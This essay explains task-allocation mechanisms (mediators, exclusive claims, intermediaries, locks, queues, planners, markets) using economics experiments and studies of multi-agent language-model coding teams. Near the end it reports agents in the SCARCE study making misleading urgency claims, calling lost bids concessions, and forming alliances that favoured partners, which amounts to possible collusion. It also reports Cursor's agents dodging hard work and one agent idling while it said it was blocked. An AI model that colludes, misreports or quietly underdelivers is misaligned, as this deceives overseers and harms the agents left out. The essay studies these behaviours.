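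A coin toss can't make an agent accept a task it would rather leave. If the smaller project were worth 4, the agent who lost the toss would still choose the larger project and earn 5.

The same problem limits signals in the four-agent example. A trusted mediator could tell each agent only its own task, so that an agent told to take A wouldn't know where the others were going. That agent would gain 1 by moving to B if it were alone on A, but lose 0.5 if all four were there. For agents to follow its instructions, the mediator would have to send all four to A at least half as often as it sent one there alone. Compared with having everyone on B, sending one agent to A adds 2 to the total, while sending all four there reduces it by 10. The losses would therefore outweigh the gains, and no signal can raise the average total above 12.

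Signals are more useful once a payment or a new sharing rule has made the split of three and one stable, because the agents can then use a random draw to decide who takes A. Numbering the agents also works, as it did for copies of a language model, but if the numbers are fixed, the same agent gets the worse task every time.

### Exclusive claims

An *exclusive claim* reserves a task for one agent. In the earlier case of projects worth 10 and 4, the first researcher to reach the larger one could claim it. The second would then choose the project worth 4 over nothing, and the team would produce 14 instead of 10.

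The designer can also limit a task to several places. The table shows how this changes the four-agent example.

| Places on A | Places on B | Stable assignments | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | All on A, or all on B | 2 or 12 |
| 1 | No limit | All on B | 12 |
| No limit | 3 | All on A, or three on B and one on A | 2 or 14 |
| 1 | 3 | Three on B and one on A | 14 |

The limit on A removes the coordination failure, because three of the agents can only choose B. The limit on B removes the crowding loss, because the agent on A cannot join the others. Gong and colleagues' numbered places have a similar effect. They discourage surplus agents from joining a task, because those agents would be doing pointless work.

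Claims change who gets a task's value but not how it is divided. The agents who claim B first earn 4 and the slowest earns 2, so agents may waste effort racing for places. The designer also has to know how many places each task should have and deal with agents who claim a place and then do nothing.

### Handing the decision to one member

When the Bologna students could fund any of four identical projects, they often spread their tokens across several and funded none. In *Delegation and Coordination with Multiple Threshold Public Goods*, Corazzini and colleagues tested whether groups do better if they can hand their tokens to one member.

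Students in Milan played in groups of four by the Bologna rules, with 55 tokens each per round and a threshold of 132, but chose among 12 projects. Four projects gave a bonus of 30 points and eight gave 20, and the experimenters changed which four gave 30 after every fourth round. In some groups, the computer picked one member at random each round to be an intermediary. The other three could send that member any number of tokens before everyone decided what to contribute. Each column of the table covers 18 groups.

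| | No intermediary | Intermediary may keep the tokens | Intermediary must pass them on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that funded a project, all rounds | 39% | 30% | 66% |
| Groups that funded a project, round 1 | 0% | 39% | 50% |
| Groups that funded a project, round 12 | 50% | 11% | 44% |
| Tokens sent to the intermediary per round | – | 48 | 85 |
| Average earnings (points) | 133 | 128 | 162 |

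With an intermediary, group members no longer have to guess which project to fund, but an unrestricted intermediary has a strong reason to keep their tokens. Suppose the intermediary has 55 tokens and each of the three others sends it 33, for a total of 154. It would earn 206 points by funding a better project, but 308 by keeping everything, at 2 points a token. If it has to pass on the 99 tokens it received, it does best to add 33 of its own and earn 206 points. If it adds nothing, the project fails and it earns 110.

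Students seem to have understood this. When the intermediary could keep the tokens, the amount sent fell from 76 in the first round to 21 in the last. Groups with such an intermediary also contributed less than groups with none, although the difference in how often the two kinds of group funded a project could be due to chance.

The bound intermediary helped most when the group had no history to rely on. In rounds 5 and 9, when the better projects had just changed, 67% of groups with a bound intermediary funded a project, compared with 0% and 6% of groups without one. Groups without an intermediary usually recovered over the next three rounds, apparently by using their first contributions as signals. Corazzini and colleagues estimate that an intermediary's running costs would have to reach about 21.5% to cancel the benefit.

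### Software agents that choose their own subtasks

Developers have tried most of these methods on teams of language-model agents that write software. Nearly all such teams work on one project for one user, so the results show how well agents coordinate but not what they do when their interests conflict.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, March 2026), a Princeton-led study, compares assigned with self-chosen work most directly. Teams of one to five copies of the same model worked on 20 programming subtasks. The study covered three models and three projects: a mathematics library, a data analysis and a graphics program. In the most parallel version, 18 subtasks were independent of one another, while in the most sequential, 16 formed a chain in which each needed the one before. The study ran each combination five times.

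In one experiment, a program divided the subtasks among the agents before they started. In the other, the agents claimed subtasks themselves while exchanging messages.

| | Assigned in advance | Chosen by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed compared with one agent | 1.36 times | 0.88 times |
| Median number of failed tests | 4 | 19 |
| Median wait for the slowest agent in a round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

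A typical team that chose its own work was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote teammates' finished files, and started subtasks before the ones they depended on were ready. In one run, three copies of Gemini 3 Flash all claimed the same subtask in the first round, and their plans differed on how many decimal places to use. The agents in a round all replied at once, so none could see the others' claims before making its own. Self-organising teams also sent more messages and had more idle rounds, in which an agent talked but finished nothing. One copy of Claude sent the same message for 13 rounds in a row, saying that it was blocked and standing by.

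The one advantage of choosing freely was that agents could take over a slow teammate's unfinished subtasks, so the team spent less time waiting.

The program that assigned the work knew every subtask and dependency from the start, an advantage few real planners have. On the other hand, Mieczkowski and colleagues repeated runs that hit the time limit and left out those that kept failing. Only self-organising teams hit the limit, so the figures make these teams look somewhat better than they were.

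The structure of the work also limits how much any method can speed it up. Five agents can finish a project at most 3.6 times as fast as one if 90% of it can be done in parallel, and at most 1.2 times as fast if only 20% can.

### Locks and queues

Computer systems often use a *lock* to stop two programs from changing the same thing at the same time. One program holds the lock while the others wait. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, tried this with agents that shared a file listing who was doing what. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three and spent most of their time waiting.

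Replacing the locks with a check for outdated information made the system sturdier, but the agents avoided the hard parts of the project and made small, safe changes instead. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* explains that they were avoiding conflicts with one another's work. A large change is more likely to cause such a conflict, so the small change corresponds to the hare in a stag hunt. Agents can choose it even when they all want the project to succeed.

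Claims work better when they cover separate tasks instead of one shared file. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a project at the AI company Anthropic in which 16 copies of Claude wrote a compiler. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the software that stored the code forced the second to pick another. There was no planner, and agents usually took the "next most obvious" problem. In two weeks they produced a 100,000-line compiler at a cost of just under $20,000.

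The claims stopped helping when the agents turned to the Linux kernel. With hundreds of failing tests, each agent could fix a different one, but compiling the kernel was a single task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with an established compiler and only a random selection of files with the new one, so different agents met different bugs. An exclusive claim therefore helps only if someone has already divided the work into parts that agents can do separately.

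*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, June 2026) puts the tasks in a shared queue. The first agent to claim a task gets it, and an agent can hold only one unfinished claim. Each agent sees who owns each task and whether the owner is still running. If an owner stops without finishing, an agent that needs the result builds it itself, reusing whatever the owner had shared. This avoids the abandoned locks that troubled Cursor.

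On one programming task, four agents spent 2% of their time waiting when they used the queue and 44% when a main agent handed out the work. They finished 5.5 times sooner with the queue. On ten long tasks, two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 with the queue succeeded 93% of the time and took 65 minutes on average, compared with 82% and 131 minutes for a single agent. Four agents were faster than two but 3 to 4 points less accurate, because each relied more on parts that others had built.

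The largest of these teams claims tasks more loosely. *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, September 2026) ran up to 1,024 agents without a planner. Each agent announces what it will work on, and agents with overlapping plans settle who does what by direct message. The agents had six hours to rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats, without seeing its code. One agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51%, and 1,024 passed 55%, so the last eightfold increase added only 4 points.

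Agents in the larger teams also developed some division of labour. In the team of 1,024, some specialised in merging other agents' work. An agent with finished code could ask several of them to merge it, accept the first to reply and cancel the other requests. The agents devised this form of exclusive claim themselves.

### Planner, queue or market

To fix the problems with its locks, Cursor introduced planning agents that divide up the project. Workers then complete one task each without talking to one another. This solved most of the coordination problems, but early versions created new bottlenecks. In one, the whole system waited for its slowest worker. In a later one, a single agent had to plan, supervise, review and merge, and it became overloaded. Cursor then let planners hand parts of the project to other planners.

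Planners can also interfere with each other. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, two planners would sometimes build the same thing in different places without knowing it. Cursor responded by having agents record their decisions in shared documents and adding a neutral agent to settle conflicts. When it had the old and new systems rebuild the same database program, the old one produced more than 70,000 conflicting edits and the new one fewer than 1,000.

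In a market, agents bid for tasks. In *Diagon*, a test environment for such markets, an agent lists a task and a reward, and others submit sealed bids with a price and a proposal. The agent that listed the task can't do it itself.

| | Planner | Queue with exclusive claims | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information needed | The planner must understand the whole project | Agents must see which tasks are open, and someone must have divided up the work | Each agent must know its own costs and chance of success |
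| Delay | Workers wait for the planner, and sometimes for the slowest worker | Short if tasks are separate, long if agents share one lock | Agents must bid before the work starts |
| Main points of failure | The planner | Agents that stop while holding a claim | Agents that win with overconfident bids |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a single supervisor for well-defined work and teams of three to five agents. It warns that language models often overrate their abilities, so a market should consider an agent's past success as well as its stated confidence. If the winner of a task fails, the market can offer the task to the remaining agents. *MarketBench* (2026) stresses that agents in a market need to predict accurately whether they will succeed and what the task will cost.

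A market can still be cheap to run. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents bid for steps in gathering and combining news, all using a small model. On its own, the small model succeeded in 48% of tasks and a more powerful model in 79%. The market closed 82% of that gap for about a tenth of the powerful model's cost.

Designers can also combine a planner with a queue. In *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues, 2026), a lead agent maintains a chart of subtasks, and workers can claim any that are ready. The lead takes back work from agents that stall. Across three kinds of programming work, teams of five succeeded 80% of the time with this method, compared with 70% when a leader assigned everything and 74% with no leader. Chance could explain these differences, but the combined method used about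 55% as many tokens (the units in which models read and write text) as the method that used the next fewest.

A self-interested agent that a planner sends to A would gain by going to B, so the planner must be able to enforce its decision. A queue can enforce an assignment if the software refuses surplus claims. A market instead changes the payoffs. If each of the three agents on B paid 0.5 to whoever took A, all four would earn 3.5, which is better for everyone than sharing B four ways.

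### Agents with goals of their own

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to studying agents with private interests. Five agents each had their own program to rebuild, with a private deadline and usually 1,000 credits. They could run code only on one shared machine, one at a time, so each agent's turn delayed the others. Before each set of turns, each agent said what position in the order and how much time it wanted, and made a bid. The agents could then send private messages before voting on the order, which a scheduler used to assign the machine.

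The prompt told agents to treat the bids as the main guide. Recent models added rules of their own. Claude Opus 5 exchanged favours in 19% of rounds and GLM-5.3 in 18%. GLM-5.3 also formed lasting alliances in 27% of rounds. Most older or smaller models did neither and relied on simple conventions, such as letting the shortest job go first. In one case, agents agreed to break ties by task number, which each could apply without further discussion.

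Promises that would be worthless in a single round can hold when agents meet again, because an agent that breaks one may lose later favours. One agent gave up a better place to keep an earlier deal, writing that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Such cooperation depends on memory, and GLM-5.3's favours and alliances disappeared when Kumar and colleagues removed its memory of earlier rounds. Even with memory, some alliances broke down into bidding wars late in the run.

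The agents' messages were often unreliable. Agents weren't supposed to reveal their remaining time, so nobody could check a claim of urgency, and some agents that had lost a bid described their place as a concession. Extra credits didn't guarantee lasting control. In one test with GLM-5.3, an agent that started with 500 extra credits won first place in 45% of rounds while it had more than two-thirds of its budget left, but in only 11% once it had less than a third.

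The private deals also harmed some agents. In up to 6% of rounds, depending on the model, allies gave the machine to a favoured partner over an agent with a similar claim. Two agents that take turns winning are sharing a scarce resource, but they may also be colluding, as bidders sometimes do in an ordinary auction. Kumar and colleagues did not establish whether the informal rules helped the group as a whole. They also did not compare the rules with a central scheduler, so it is unknown whether these agents would have finished more work if a planner had given them turns.
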